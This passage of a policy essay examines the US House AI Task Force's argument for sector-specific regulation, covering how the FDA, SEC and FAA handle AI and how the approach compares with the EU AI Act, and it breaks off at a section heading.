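# The House AI Task Force's case for sector regulators instead of a new AI agency

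## What the task force recommended and why

No single federal agency regulates artificial intelligence in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI in medical devices, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises the brokers and investment advisers who use it, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) would have to approve any AI that helped fly an airliner. Each works under laws that Congress wrote for its own field. In December 2024 a task force of the House of Representatives advised Congress to keep and strengthen this arrangement. Its chair went further in remarks to reporters and argued against creating a new agency for AI.

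Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, set up the Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence on 20 February 2024, with 12 members from each party. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired it, with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, as co-chair. Obernolte is the only member of Congress with a graduate degree in AI, according to the Ripon Society (2025), a Republican policy group. Lieu said in the announcement that he had majored in computer science (Office of the Speaker of the House, 2024). The members met 25 times that year, heard more than 100 experts, and published a unanimous 253-page report on 17 December. It has 15 chapters, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations, though the co-chairs' covering letter gives the number of recommendations as 85.

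Three terms recur in the debate over regulating AI. Under *sectoral regulation*, each regulator governs AI in its own field under that field's law. The FDA, for instance, decides whether a hospital may buy software that looks for tumours in X-rays. A *horizontal law* is one law for AI across all fields. The leading example, the European Union's AI Act, covers both software that screens job applicants and software that helps to mark school exams. A *dedicated AI regulator* is a public body whose main task is to regulate AI, with power to make or enforce binding rules. It might inspect a powerful chatbot before release, whether the eventual customers were banks or schools. A country can have a horizontal law without a dedicated regulator if it leaves enforcement to existing agencies.

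### The written principle and the spoken one

The members put seven principles at the front of their report. One is to "Affirm the use of a Sectoral Regulatory Structure", which they explain under the heading "Support Sector-Specific Policies". They ask sector regulators to use their existing authority to respond to AI in the fields they know. They also propose a federal repository of expertise, data, computing power and evaluations (tests of what an AI system can do and how it fails) that all these regulators could share.

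The members name no agency in the principle and don't argue against creating a new one. Someone who wanted a dedicated AI regulator to work alongside the FDA and the SEC could consistently endorse it. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, went well beyond what the members wrote when it told its readers that the task force had "unequivocally rejected" a new AI agency.

On the day the task force published its report, Obernolte told reporters that the United States should not follow other countries in "establishing a brand new bureaucracy and a universal licensing requirement" for AI, The Hill reported. He said sector regulators "have the knowledge and the experience needed" to regulate AI in their own fields. Other members at the press conference also preferred a sector-specific approach over universal bureaucracies and licensing regimes, according to Route Fifty's *House AI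 Task Force recommends sector-specific regs in final report* (2024).

Obernolte's sentence combines two proposals, creating a new agency and requiring a licence for every AI system. A new agency could investigate accidents, or set rules only for the few companies that build the most capable models, without licensing anything. Universal licensing is the easiest version of the idea to oppose, because a two-person company with a homework app would have to apply for permission just as the largest laboratories would. The arguments against it don't necessarily apply to a smaller agency with a narrower job.

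Neither co-chair had started from this position. Law360's *House Leaders Create Bipartisan AI Task Force* reported that Obernolte, in the September before his appointment, thought Congress still had to choose between a dedicated agency and a "sectoral approach". Lieu had already called for a dedicated federal agency with expert staff. After the task force began meeting, Obernolte described the choice more narrowly to Fox News, as one between a "broad-based licensing scheme as Europe has done" and more power for existing regulators, "which is what we've been doing so far". This history may partly explain the principle's modest wording, because twenty-four members, including a co-chair who had wanted an agency, could more easily agree to support sector regulators than to condemn the alternative. That is a guess about their motives, but it fits the difference between the text and the press conference.

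### The argument in four premises

Nobody on the task force set out the whole case against a new agency in one place. Put together from the report and from its leaders' remarks, it runs as follows:

1. The risk of an AI system depends on where, and for what purpose, people use it.
2. Existing regulators have the expertise and the legal authority to manage that risk in their own fields, or Congress can give them what they lack.
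3. A separate law for AI would duplicate existing rules or misfire.
4. No risk that remains after existing regulators have done their work needs a new agency.

Therefore Congress should equip the regulators it has and create no new agency for AI.

The members wrote premises 1 and 2 into the report, and Obernolte has repeated both since. Premise 3 combines the report's warning against duplicate rules with Obernolte's worry, from his own remarks, that a law for AI would misfire. No one stated premise 4, but Obernolte's conclusion needs it because a single serious risk that only a new agency could handle would be a reason to create one, even if the FDA and the SEC did their own work well.

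### Why the place of use matters

The best support in the text for premise 1 is in the chapter on preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law). The members found that one foundation model, their term for a general-purpose AI model with many uses, may need different rules in different sectors. A bank and a hospital may well buy the same model, but the bank's customers need protection from unfair refusals of credit, while the hospital's patients need protection from wrong diagnoses. A rule that covered only the model, without addressing lending or medicine, would suit neither well.

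Obernolte has argued that the same AI model can carry completely different risks depending on where it is deployed. In February 2025, he illustrated this by comparing a medical device with a video game, in remarks that appear in the Franklin Center's *Obernolte, Bera Discuss Future of AI, Bipartisan Task Force* (2025). A year later, at a telecommunications industry conference in Washington, he used a pacemaker as the medical device. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported him saying that a model could be "unacceptably risky" in a pacemaker and "completely benign" in a game.

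Suppose, for example, that an AI model misreads one signal in every 100,000. A human heart beats about 100,000 times a day, so a pacemaker that relied on the model to read each beat would make about one mistake a day, and a badly timed pulse can, at worst, set off a dangerous heart rhythm. If the model controlled an opponent in a video game, the same error rate would mean one bad move in 100,000, which most players would never notice. If a regulator had to set a single permissible error rate for the model, a limit strict enough for the pacemaker would force game studios to pay for medical-grade testing, while a limit that suited the studios would put patients in danger. It makes more sense to set a limit for each use, and the people who set it for pacemakers need to understand hearts.

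The reasoning so far is sound, and it rules out any scheme that treats all uses of a model alike. It is a weaker argument against a new agency, because a single AI regulator could write one rule for pacemakers and another for games, just as the FDA already has different rules for bandages and heart valves. The conclusion that different agencies should write the rules also depends on premise 2, the claim that those agencies already have the expertise.

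Premise 1 also has a limit. The pacemaker and the game are both products that a company has chosen to build, and the danger arises from that choice. A model that could walk a malicious user through making a biological weapon is dangerous in any product, and arguably as soon as someone can steal a copy. Obernolte's wording leaves room for such cases, because he told an industry group in April 2025 that the risks of deployment are "highly contextual", not entirely so. He cited the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body. But NIST wrote that framework as voluntary guidance for organisations in every sector. It evidently thought that one general method could serve many fields, so long as those who applied it looked hard at the particular use.

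### What the regulators would need

At the press conference, Obernolte said sector regulators had the necessary knowledge. Four months later, in the same April speech, he seemed to contradict this: "We can't expect all of our sectoral regulators to be experts on AI". Nextgov's *Obernolte calls on fellow lawmakers to tackle sector-specific AI regulation* (2025) reports that in the speech he also asked Congress to give regulators methods for testing and evaluating AI, "regulatory sandboxes" (controlled settings in which a regulator can watch a new system work before its general release), and pools of technical staff for agencies to borrow.

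The two statements are consistent if they refer to different kinds of knowledge. An FDA reviewer knows what an irregular heartbeat does to a patient and how large a clinical trial should be, but may not know why a model that performed well on one hospital's records fails on another's. Premise 2 is therefore about which kind of knowledge is easier to supply from outside. Obernolte is betting that it is easier for Congress to lend AI specialists to existing regulators than to teach an AI agency about hearts, securities, and aircraft.

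The shared repository is meant to make sector regulation workable. If the FDA, the SEC and the FAA each need to find out whether a model behaves differently when its surroundings change, one team can design the test and all three can adapt it. Without such a team, each agency has to compete with the others and with AI companies to hire its own specialists, and then "reinvent the wheel", as Obernolte put it. He has since proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department do this work. *US Representative Obernolte calls for 'hub and spoke' AI legislation* (Whitford, 2026) reports that he calls the whole arrangement "hub and spoke". The hub would develop the tools, and the spokes, the sector regulators, would write and enforce the rules.

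The plan therefore has a centre, but unlike a dedicated AI regulator, that centre could not order a company to do anything. The plan also depends on Congress to create the repository and pay for it, which the agencies cannot do themselves. The two halves of premise 2 therefore need different kinds of evidence, because the claim that existing regulators have the expertise describes the present, while the claim that Congress can give them what they lack is a forecast about Congress.

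### Old problems and new ones

Obernolte also said at the launch that AI in America is "already largely regulated" and that the common fear that it isn't is "absolutely not true", according to Insurance Journal's *US House Task Force Releases 'Blueprint' for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024). He was referring to technology-neutral rules, which apply to an act or an outcome whatever tool brought it about. Someone who uses AI to clone a voice and empty a pensioner's bank account commits fraud, just as someone who imitates the voice without AI does. If lawmakers concentrate on such outcomes, Obernolte added, they need not worry about "defining exactly what AI is or is not". This is the part of premise 3 about laws misfiring. A law for AI has to define AI, and a poor definition will catch harmless software or miss dangerous software.

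The members turned the other half, the worry about duplication, into a test. Before anyone proposes a new rule, they advised, policymakers should ask which of three descriptions fits the problem:

- The problem is new, because AI can now do something that was impossible before.
- The problem is old, but AI has changed it significantly.
- The problem is old, and AI has left it much as it was.

An ordinary theft that involves AI belongs in the last group. The law against theft already covers it, so the police need no new statute, though they may need training. Forged video is an old problem that AI has changed. People could always fake evidence, but it used to take skill and money, so Congress might have to adjust the existing law on fraud or elections. A program that commits an offence its user neither ordered nor foresaw is closer to a new problem.

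The structure of the test favours existing agencies. If AI has not changed a problem, the agency that enforces the current rule continues to do so. If AI has changed a problem, the natural remedy is to amend the rule, which stays with the same agency. Only a new problem raises the question of a new institution, and even then lawmakers following the sectoral principle would first consider the regulator whose work is closest to it. Anyone who wants a new agency has to show both that the problem is new and that no existing body can take it on.

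The test is a reasonable guard against redundant law, and NetChoice welcomed the report partly for that reason. But it considers problems one at a time, and some arguments for a dedicated regulator are not about individual problems. Suppose ten agencies each face a small, familiar problem caused by the same flaw in one model. Each might count as an old problem for an existing agency, and nobody would be responsible for raising the flaw with the developer.

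### One step at a time

The members' advice on pace also supports relying on sector regulators. They recommended an incremental approach, in which Congress legislates on AI in stages and returns to the subject as the technology changes. Obernolte said Congress should divide the work into "bite-sized pieces", because lawmakers would be "foolish" to think they already understood AI well enough to settle everything in "one big bill".

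Existing agencies suit that method. If Congress decides next year that the FDA needs clearer authority over devices whose software changes after sale, it can pass a short amendment. A new agency would need a large statute first, because Congress would have to define its subject, powers, budget and boundaries with every other regulator before it could open. Obernolte thinks Congress knows too little to make those decisions. He also had a commercial reason for caution, because there was "a lot of fear and mistrust among investors" about how Washington would regulate AI, and he hoped a bipartisan report would calm it.

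Ignorance about AI can also be a reason to create an agency, though. Congress is slow, and if the field changes every few months, it may be safer to have an expert body that can revise a rule or withdraw a bad one without waiting for a vote in both chambers. Incrementalism is a strong argument against writing detailed AI rules into statute, but a weaker one against a small agency with limited powers, which Congress could enlarge or close as it learned more. The preference for small bills has not proved permanent either. In April 2026, Obernolte and Lieu combined many separate proposals into the American Leadership in AI Act, which PYMNTS's *Bipartisan Pair of Lawmakers Introduce Omnibus AI Bill* (2026) described as an omnibus.

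### The unstated premise

The members acknowledged that they had not studied every risk that might be left over for a new agency. They described their report as "not the final word on AI" and listed antitrust, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and international cooperation among the subjects they had not fully explored. Obernolte spoke of gaps that existing rules and regulators do not cover, and presented the report as an effort to fill them. He evidently expected existing bodies to be able to do so. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, has noted that by July 2026 he was working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on the FRONTIER Act, a draft law with a more specific target.

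Six months after the report came out, Lieu (2025) wrote in the *Los Angeles Times* about a larger omission. The task force had not discussed general-purpose AI agents, which carry out many kinds of task for a user with little supervision, because "they weren't really a thing yet". One agent might book a flight, move money between accounts and reply to a doctor's letter, so its work could fall under several regulators without any of them being responsible for the agent as a whole. Lieu asked the House to turn the task force into a select committee with its own staff and the power to question witnesses under oath, but he did not renew the call for a dedicated agency in the article.

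## How the FDA, SEC and FAA have handled AI

The second premise is that existing regulators have the expertise and authority to manage AI or can get them from Congress, but the task force examined some regulators much more closely than others. The report's healthcare chapter covers the FDA, while its finance chapter has more about other regulators than about the SEC. The members listed transportation among the areas they had not fully explored, though aviation appears as an example in the chapter on standards. Most of the evidence on the SEC and the FAA therefore has to come from outside the report.

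### The FDA: many devices, thin evidence

When a company makes software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, the FDA first decides whether it is a medical device. That depends mainly on what the company intends the software to do, so a diagnostic program counts as a device but an appointment-booking program doesn't. The FDA then sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most AI products fall in the middle class, and their makers usually use the 510(k) route, named after a section of the law, which requires them to show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. If no comparable product exists, the company can use the De Novo route and show independently that the device is safe and effective. The riskiest devices need full premarket approval, usually with clinical trials.

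The choice of route matters because 510(k) doesn't require a company to try its product on new patients. The company can often run the software on stored scans and compare the results with doctors' findings. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,247 AI devices on an earlier version of the agency's public list, 96 per cent of which had come through 510(k).

AI devices also change after sale, whenever the maker retrains them. Under the older rules, a significant change required a new application. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve plans for future changes in advance. A plan states what the company will alter and how it will test the result, and once it is approved the company can make those changes without applying again. The agency's final guidance on these plans dates from August 2025, according to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor. The plans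 address a real hazard, because *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* lists software changes among the notable causes of recalls. This is probably the best example in Obernolte's favour, because Congress fixed a rule that suited AI badly by amending the law of the agency that already understood the products.

Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Doctors can also send in reports. If a defect emerges, the company usually starts a recall, which may only mean correcting the software without removing the device. This system works reasonably well when a machine breaks, but a decline in accuracy is harder to notice. If a hospital buys a new scanner and the software that reads its scans starts to miss one bleed in ten instead of one in twenty, a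 doctor who trusts the software may never find out. The task force also had doubts about this stage, and advised Congress to explore whether the FDA needs stronger laws to monitor AI after sale.

The members reported that the FDA had authorised more than 800 AI devices, none of which used generative AI (the kind that produces text or images). By September 2026 the FDA's list had grown to 1,614, and The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* still found no generative products among them. Both figures are approximate because the FDA compiles the list by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, and it warns that the list isn't comprehensive.

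In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 devices with the FDA's recall records. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices, or about 6 per cent of the total devices. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. After adjusting for year of clearance, medical specialty and type of manufacturer, they found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

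A later analysis makes that last result look less certain. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024, by which time companies had recalled 43. They had recalled 7.8 per cent of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6 per cent of those with one, but the gap shrank after adjustment for other features of the devices. For a typical radiology product with no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9 per cent without a study and 3.7 per cent with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost completely. Whether the product combined software with hardware made a much bigger difference to the chance of a recall.

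Recalls also capture only failures that somebody noticed. Ren and colleagues found no safety reports for 826 of the 903 devices in the American and European records they searched. Those devices may work well, or nobody may have been in a position to see them fail.

Trials that follow patients could help settle the matter, but they are rare. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 devices to registered prospective trials, and found three for which researchers had evaluated outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. The title's focus on those three is a little unfair to the FDA, since software that measures heart chamber size hardly needs a trial that measures deaths. But 34 is still a low number for a group of products that already help doctors read mammograms and plan operations.

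The weakness is in the legal standard, which lets a company get a product cleared because it resembles an earlier one. Lunde points out that many of the earlier products lacked good evidence themselves. This doesn't suggest that FDA reviewers lack medical knowledge, and a new AI agency that applied the same standard would have cleared the same devices.

Generative AI is a harder test for the FDA. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper asking the public how it should assess the risks of generative devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). This was twenty months after the task force's report, and the agency with the most experience of AI was still collecting opinions on how to regulate the most widely used kind. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI was among the agency's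 priorities for device guidance in the 2027 fiscal year. People also ask general chatbots about symptoms such as chest pain, but the FDA generally won't review a chatbot that its maker doesn't offer for diagnosis, even if many customers use it that way.

### The SEC: a rule that never took effect

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on "predictive data analytics". Its chair at the time, Gary Gensler, worried that trading apps and automated advisers could learn what makes each customer trade and use it against them. For example, an app might detect that a customer buys risky options after a cheerful notification. A broker that earns money on each trade would then have a reason to send more notifications, even if the trades are bad for the customer.

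The SEC's proposal would have required brokers and investment advisers to check the technology they used with investors for conflicts of interest that put the firm ahead of the customer. Firms would have had to eliminate those conflicts or neutralise their effects, and disclosing them would not have been enough.

Critics objected partly to the SEC's proposed definition, which covered any algorithm, model or "similar method or process" that predicts or guides investment behaviour. Hester Peirce, a Republican commissioner who voted against the proposal, and many firms argued that this could include an ordinary spreadsheet. Critics also thought the rule redundant, because brokers already had to act in a retail customer's best interest and advisers already owed their clients a fiduciary duty. They particularly disliked that a firm would no longer be able to deal with a conflict by disclosing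 it and getting the client's consent.

The SEC's authority was also in question. In June 2024 a federal appeals court struck down the agency's separate rules on private funds. The court held that one of the provisions behind those rules protected only retail customers. The SEC had relied on the same provision for its analytics proposal, which also covered investors in private funds. A year later, under a new chair, Paul Atkins, the SEC withdrew the proposal and 13 others that Gensler had left unfinished.

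The SEC identified a specific way for software to harm investors and knew the business well enough to see who would profit, so this history doesn't show a failure to understand AI. But the SEC's definition also covered harmless software, which is the problem Obernolte expects from a general AI law. Sectoral regulation evidently doesn't remove that problem, because a sector regulator that wants a special rule for AI also has to define what the rule covers.

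The SEC had an easier time where it could use a technology-neutral rule. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. The SEC didn't have to define AI to bring those cases, because advisers may not mislead their clients about anything important.

Gensler also had a larger fear, which the proposal did not address. He told the *Financial Times* in October 2023 that many financial firms might come to rely on the same underlying model and all make the same mistake at once. He thought regulators would struggle with this because most of their rules apply to individual institutions. Even if ten brokers each passed an inspection, a flaw in the model they share could still set off a market panic.

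### The FAA: software that nobody wrote line by line

Aviation regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to be extremely improbable, which by convention means no more than about one in a billion flight hours. Testing alone can't establish that, because a single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours. So the FAA also examines how engineers built an aircraft's software.

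The usual method is an industry standard called DO-178C, which the FAA accepts as a way to meet its rules. Engineers write down what the system must do and break this into detailed requirements. They trace each piece of code back to a requirement and forward to a test, and they must remove or justify any code that doesn't trace to a requirement. For the most critical software, they must also show that their tests exercised every decision in the program.

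To build a neural network that recognises runways from a camera in the aircraft's nose, engineers use a training program that adjusts millions of numbers until the network gives the right answers on a large set of labelled pictures. They don't write a rule for what a runway looks like. The network may be required to recognise a wet runway, but the engineers can't point to the numbers that meet that requirement. The check on test coverage also loses most of its value. The code mostly multiplies and adds, and performs the same steps for every picture, so one photograph can exercise nearly all of it. The inspector could confirm that every line works and still have little idea what the network will do in fog.

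The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, distinguishes "learned" AI, which stops changing before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in use. An inspector can test a learned system in the form in which it will fly, but a learning system might behave differently after it passes. The FAA plans to start with uses where a failure would do little harm, and to move to more critical ones as it gains experience. It also intends to rely on standards that industry and regulators agree on. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, has been working since 2019 on a standard for machine learning in aircraft.

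The FAA's roadmap describes the problem carefully and sets out a plan of work, but it doesn't give manufacturers a method for certifying a neural network that flies an airliner. This gap is less alarming than it sounds because manufacturers can't put such a system in an airliner without FAA approval, and the FAA won't approve one until it has a method. That gives the FAA time to learn. The SEC mostly doesn't approve software before firms use it, so when the agency falls behind, customers are already using the product.

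The FAA's expertise has limits, though, even with conventional software. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Investigators for a House committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much of its oversight to Boeing employees and had not properly understood the system. An agency can know its industry well and still depend on the manufacturer to explain the newest part of a product, and machine learning will probably increase that dependence.

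### Authority, staff and the courts

The task force admitted some of these weaknesses in its chapter on civil rights. It said that agencies' existing authority may not clearly apply to AI, that agencies may lack the resources and expertise to use that authority, and that a recent Supreme Court decision could make it harder for them to extend old laws to new technology.

The decision was *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, from June 2024. Herring fishers had objected to a federal rule that made them pay for the observers who monitored their catch. Since 1984, under *Chevron* deference, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice. Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means, and they can treat the agency's view as helpful but not binding. Congress can still give agencies discretion within constitutional limits.

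For AI, the ruling matters most where an agency relies on an old statute. The main statutes behind the FDA and the SEC date from the 1930s, before neural networks existed. Before 2024, an agency could defend a new AI rule by showing that it rested on a reasonable reading of such a law. Now it has to persuade a judge that its reading is the best one. This weakens the claim that regulators already have the authority they need. It doesn't help the case for a new agency much, because the same judges would hear challenges to that agency's rules, and Congress has to write clearer law under either approach.

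Congress may not do so. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gave an example in its May 2025 report *Artificial Intelligence: Use and Oversight in Financial Services*. Banks and credit unions often buy AI from outside suppliers. Bank regulators can examine many of those suppliers, but the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises credit unions, cannot. Congress gave the NCUA that power temporarily to prepare for the millennium computer bug, and let it lapse at the end of 2001. The GAO recommended in 2015 that Congress consider restoring the power, and repeated the recommendation in 2025. It also found the NCUA's guidance on managing the risks of models too limited in scope and detail. The gap in the NCUA's powers is small, well documented and easy to describe in a statute, so it is discouraging that Congress hadn't closed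 it after ten years of advice.

Agencies have also been slow to work out what powers they have. In November 2020 the White House budget office, under a 2019 executive order, told agencies to publish plans for AI regulation by May 2021 that listed their legal authorities over AI. Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho could find plans from only five of 41 agencies for their 2022 paper, *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*. Some of the others may have done the work without publishing it. Even so, it's hard to be confident that regulators have the authority they need when most hadn't publicly said what authority they had.

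All three agencies then lost staff. In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed recently hired employees across the government, including people at the FDA's device centre, some of whom the agency asked to return within days. The health department then announced that the FDA would lose about 3,500 jobs, though it promised to spare device reviewers. Atkins told Congress that spring that the SEC's workforce had shrunk by about 15 per cent. The FAA dismissed several hundred people, none of them air traffic controllers, according to the transportation secretary. Obernolte had based his case on the knowledge inside the agencies, but within months of the report the government was paying experienced staff to leave. The totals don't show how many AI specialists left.

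### How far money and new powers would go

In *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024), outside experts disagreed about whether to build on these agencies. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, praised the reliance on sector regulators because it would make oversight "both practical and precise". Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, called the approach insufficient because it was sector-based and applied only after the fact, without requiring safety measures early in development.

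Fazlullah's worry about timing is a reason to change what some regulators do, but it leaves open who should regulate AI. The FDA and the FAA are sector regulators, and both review products before anyone can sell or fly them. Congress could also give the SEC the power to review trading software in advance.

A defender of the task force can answer most of the other criticisms in the same way. Congress can raise the FDA's evidence standard if it is too low, give the credit union regulator the power to inspect suppliers, and pay for any neural network specialists the FAA needs or lend them from the shared repository. A new agency would need the same scarce specialists, and the next administration could cut its staff or drop its proposals just as easily.

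This is a good reply for problems confined to one field. But it depends on Congress, which promptly amended the law for AI devices yet took no action on credit unions for a decade. A new agency would also need an act of Congress, so doubts about lawmakers count against both plans. They may count more against the sectoral plan, because each outdated statute would need its own amendment.

The reply is weaker for Gensler's problem. More money would help the SEC study the model that ten brokers share, but it wouldn't give the SEC authority over the company that trained it. Congress could grant that authority, but it would then have to consider doing the same for the FDA if hospitals used the model, and for the bank regulators if lenders did. The developer would then answer to several agencies for the same flaw, which is the kind of duplication the task force wanted to avoid.

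## How the European Union's AI law differs

The third premise is that a separate law for AI would duplicate existing rules or fail to work as intended. The European Union adopted such a law, the AI Act, in June 2024 and amended it in July 2026, partly to remove duplication. The EU's experience is the best test of the premise so far, although many of the Act's rules don't apply yet.

Obernolte has used the EU as his main example of what to avoid. In March 2024, two weeks after the House launched the task force, he told a meeting on Capitol Hill that following the EU would mean treating AI as "a brand-new thing" that needs "a brand-new bureaucracy", and taking power from "sectoral departments like the FDA", MeriTalk reported. He also described the Act, which takes up 144 pages of the EU's Official Journal, as "a 3,000-page bill".

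### What the Act covers

The Act sorts AI mainly by use, so its drafters evidently accepted much of Obernolte's argument about pacemakers and video games. It bans a few practices outright, including social scoring, in which an organisation rates people on their behaviour and penalises them in an unrelated part of their lives.

The Act classes other uses as high-risk. It lists some of them, such as screening job applicants, marking exams and judging whether someone can repay a loan. The rest involve products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices, if the AI affects safety and the product needs an outside inspection. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the training data for bias, keep technical records, and design the system so that a person can oversee it.

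The Act also has transparency rules. Chatbot developers must make sure that users know they are dealing with AI, and companies that offer image, sound or text generators must mark the output as artificial. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test for and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons. A spam filter falls into none of these groups, so its developer has almost no obligations under the Act.

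The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the dates as they stand since the amendment.

| Rules | Main enforcer | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | National authorities | February 2025, with two more from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | The AI Office, part of the European Commission | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Transparency | National authorities | August 2026 |
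| High-risk uses on the Act's list | National authorities, including financial supervisors | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | The authorities that already supervise those products | 2 August 2028 |

The two new bans cover AI that produces sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that produces child sexual abuse material. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and to countries that were slow to set up their authorities, and acknowledges a "compliance burden that is heavier than expected". The missing standards matter because the Act's requirements are general. For example, it requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", but a developer can't do much with that until someone works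 out what level is appropriate for marking exams or scoring credit.

### Who enforces it

Obernolte's comparison with the FDA doesn't fit well, because the EU has no equivalent agency for medical devices. Private inspection firms called notified bodies check the riskier devices before sale, and national authorities police the market afterwards. Under the AI Act, the firm that inspects a device will check the AI requirements in the same procedure. After sale, the authority that already supervises the product normally enforces the Act, according to *Article 74* in the European Commission's online edition. Financial supervisors likewise enforce the Act when a bank uses high-risk AI in its financial services. A country may name a different authority in either case, but only if it ensures coordination.

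The EU's approach to aviation is even closer to the American arrangement. The Commission has to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, but they don't apply directly to aircraft, and the aviation authorities keep their existing powers.

Obernolte was right that the European Union had created a new bureaucracy. The AI Office has sole charge of the rules on general-purpose models, and the 2026 amendment widened its powers over products that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT. It also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Its officials can enter a company's premises, copy records, and order the company to explain how a system works. They can also fine the company and add daily penalties until it complies. The office is legally part of the Commission, but in substance it is a dedicated AI regulator. However, the European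 Union kept it out of most of the areas that Obernolte wanted to protect. Existing authorities still oversee products with their own safety laws and the AI that financial institutions provide as part of their regulated services.

Most developers of AI for the uses listed in the Act check their own compliance and don't need prior approval, so the Act is not the "broad-based licensing scheme" that Obernolte once described. Of the systems for those uses, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, can require an outside inspection.

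The Act differs from the American approach in two important ways. First, it applies a single set of requirements to AI used for credit scoring and exam marking, whereas in the United States a bank regulator and an education department would each write their own. Second, it gives companies some duties before anyone has put their models to a particular use. A company must inform the European Commission once it knows that a model in development will be among the most advanced, and must assess the model's systemic risks even if no bank or hospital ever buys it. The FDA regulates medical devices and the SEC regulates financial firms and securities, so neither has any reason to hear about the model at that stage.

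### A refused loan

Suppose a lender's AI model rejects a woman's application for a personal loan because her income varied too much over the past year.

In the United States, the main law is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Lenders don't have to register a credit model or show it to a regulator before using it. Bank supervisors expect banks to validate their models, but that expectation comes from guidance, and many online lenders aren't banks. A lender has more duties after it refuses an applicant. It generally has 30 days from receiving her completed application to notify her, and it must either give its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she missed the required score isn't specific enough, but "irregular income" would be acceptable if that was the real reason.

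The task force cited this duty as existing law that covers AI. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces the Act against large banks and many other lenders, stated that a lender can't excuse itself by arguing that its model is too complicated to explain. This didn't require a definition of AI, because the duty arises from the refusal. A loan officer who turned the applicant down without using any software would owe her the same letter. If she doesn't receive it, she can complain to a regulator or sue the lender for damages.

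The CFPB has since retreated on discrimination. A model that isn't given an applicant's race can still reject Black applicants more often, because it relies on details that go along with race, such as where people live or shop. The CFPB used to treat such an effect as a violation if it was unjustified, even if the lender hadn't intended it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give these cases low priority, and in November the CFPB proposed to remove this form of liability from its rules. The proposal didn't change the duty to give reasons.

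In the EU the same model is on the high-risk list. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* notes that the entry covers AI used to assess a person's creditworthiness, with an exception for fraud detection. From December 2027 the developer will have to complete the high-risk checks and register the model in an EU database before selling it. The lender must assess how the model could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it, and appoint trained staff to oversee it. A lender that builds its own model has both sets of duties.

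The lender must also tell the applicant that it uses high-risk AI to make or assist decisions about her. Under the Act's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, she can ask what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The national financial supervisor would normally enforce these rules. There is a large exception for models already in use before December 2027. The high-risk rules won't apply to them until their design changes significantly.

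A European refused a loan today has to rely on laws other than the AI Act. Data protection law entitles her to meaningful information about the logic of a fully automated decision, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A revised consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, lets her ask for an explanation and a human review when the lender has used automated processing. The AI Act's own right to an explanation may not add much. An article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that it "lingers in the shadow" of the older right in data protection law.

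So the two applicants would receive fairly similar explanations, and the American may even be better placed, since her lender must send her its reasons without being asked. The main difference is that the EU will require the developer to check in advance whether the model refuses one group far more often than another. Ten thousand accurate letters could each cite irregular income without revealing that pattern. In the United States, an examiner or a court might discover it later, if the law still treats it as a violation.

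### Duplication

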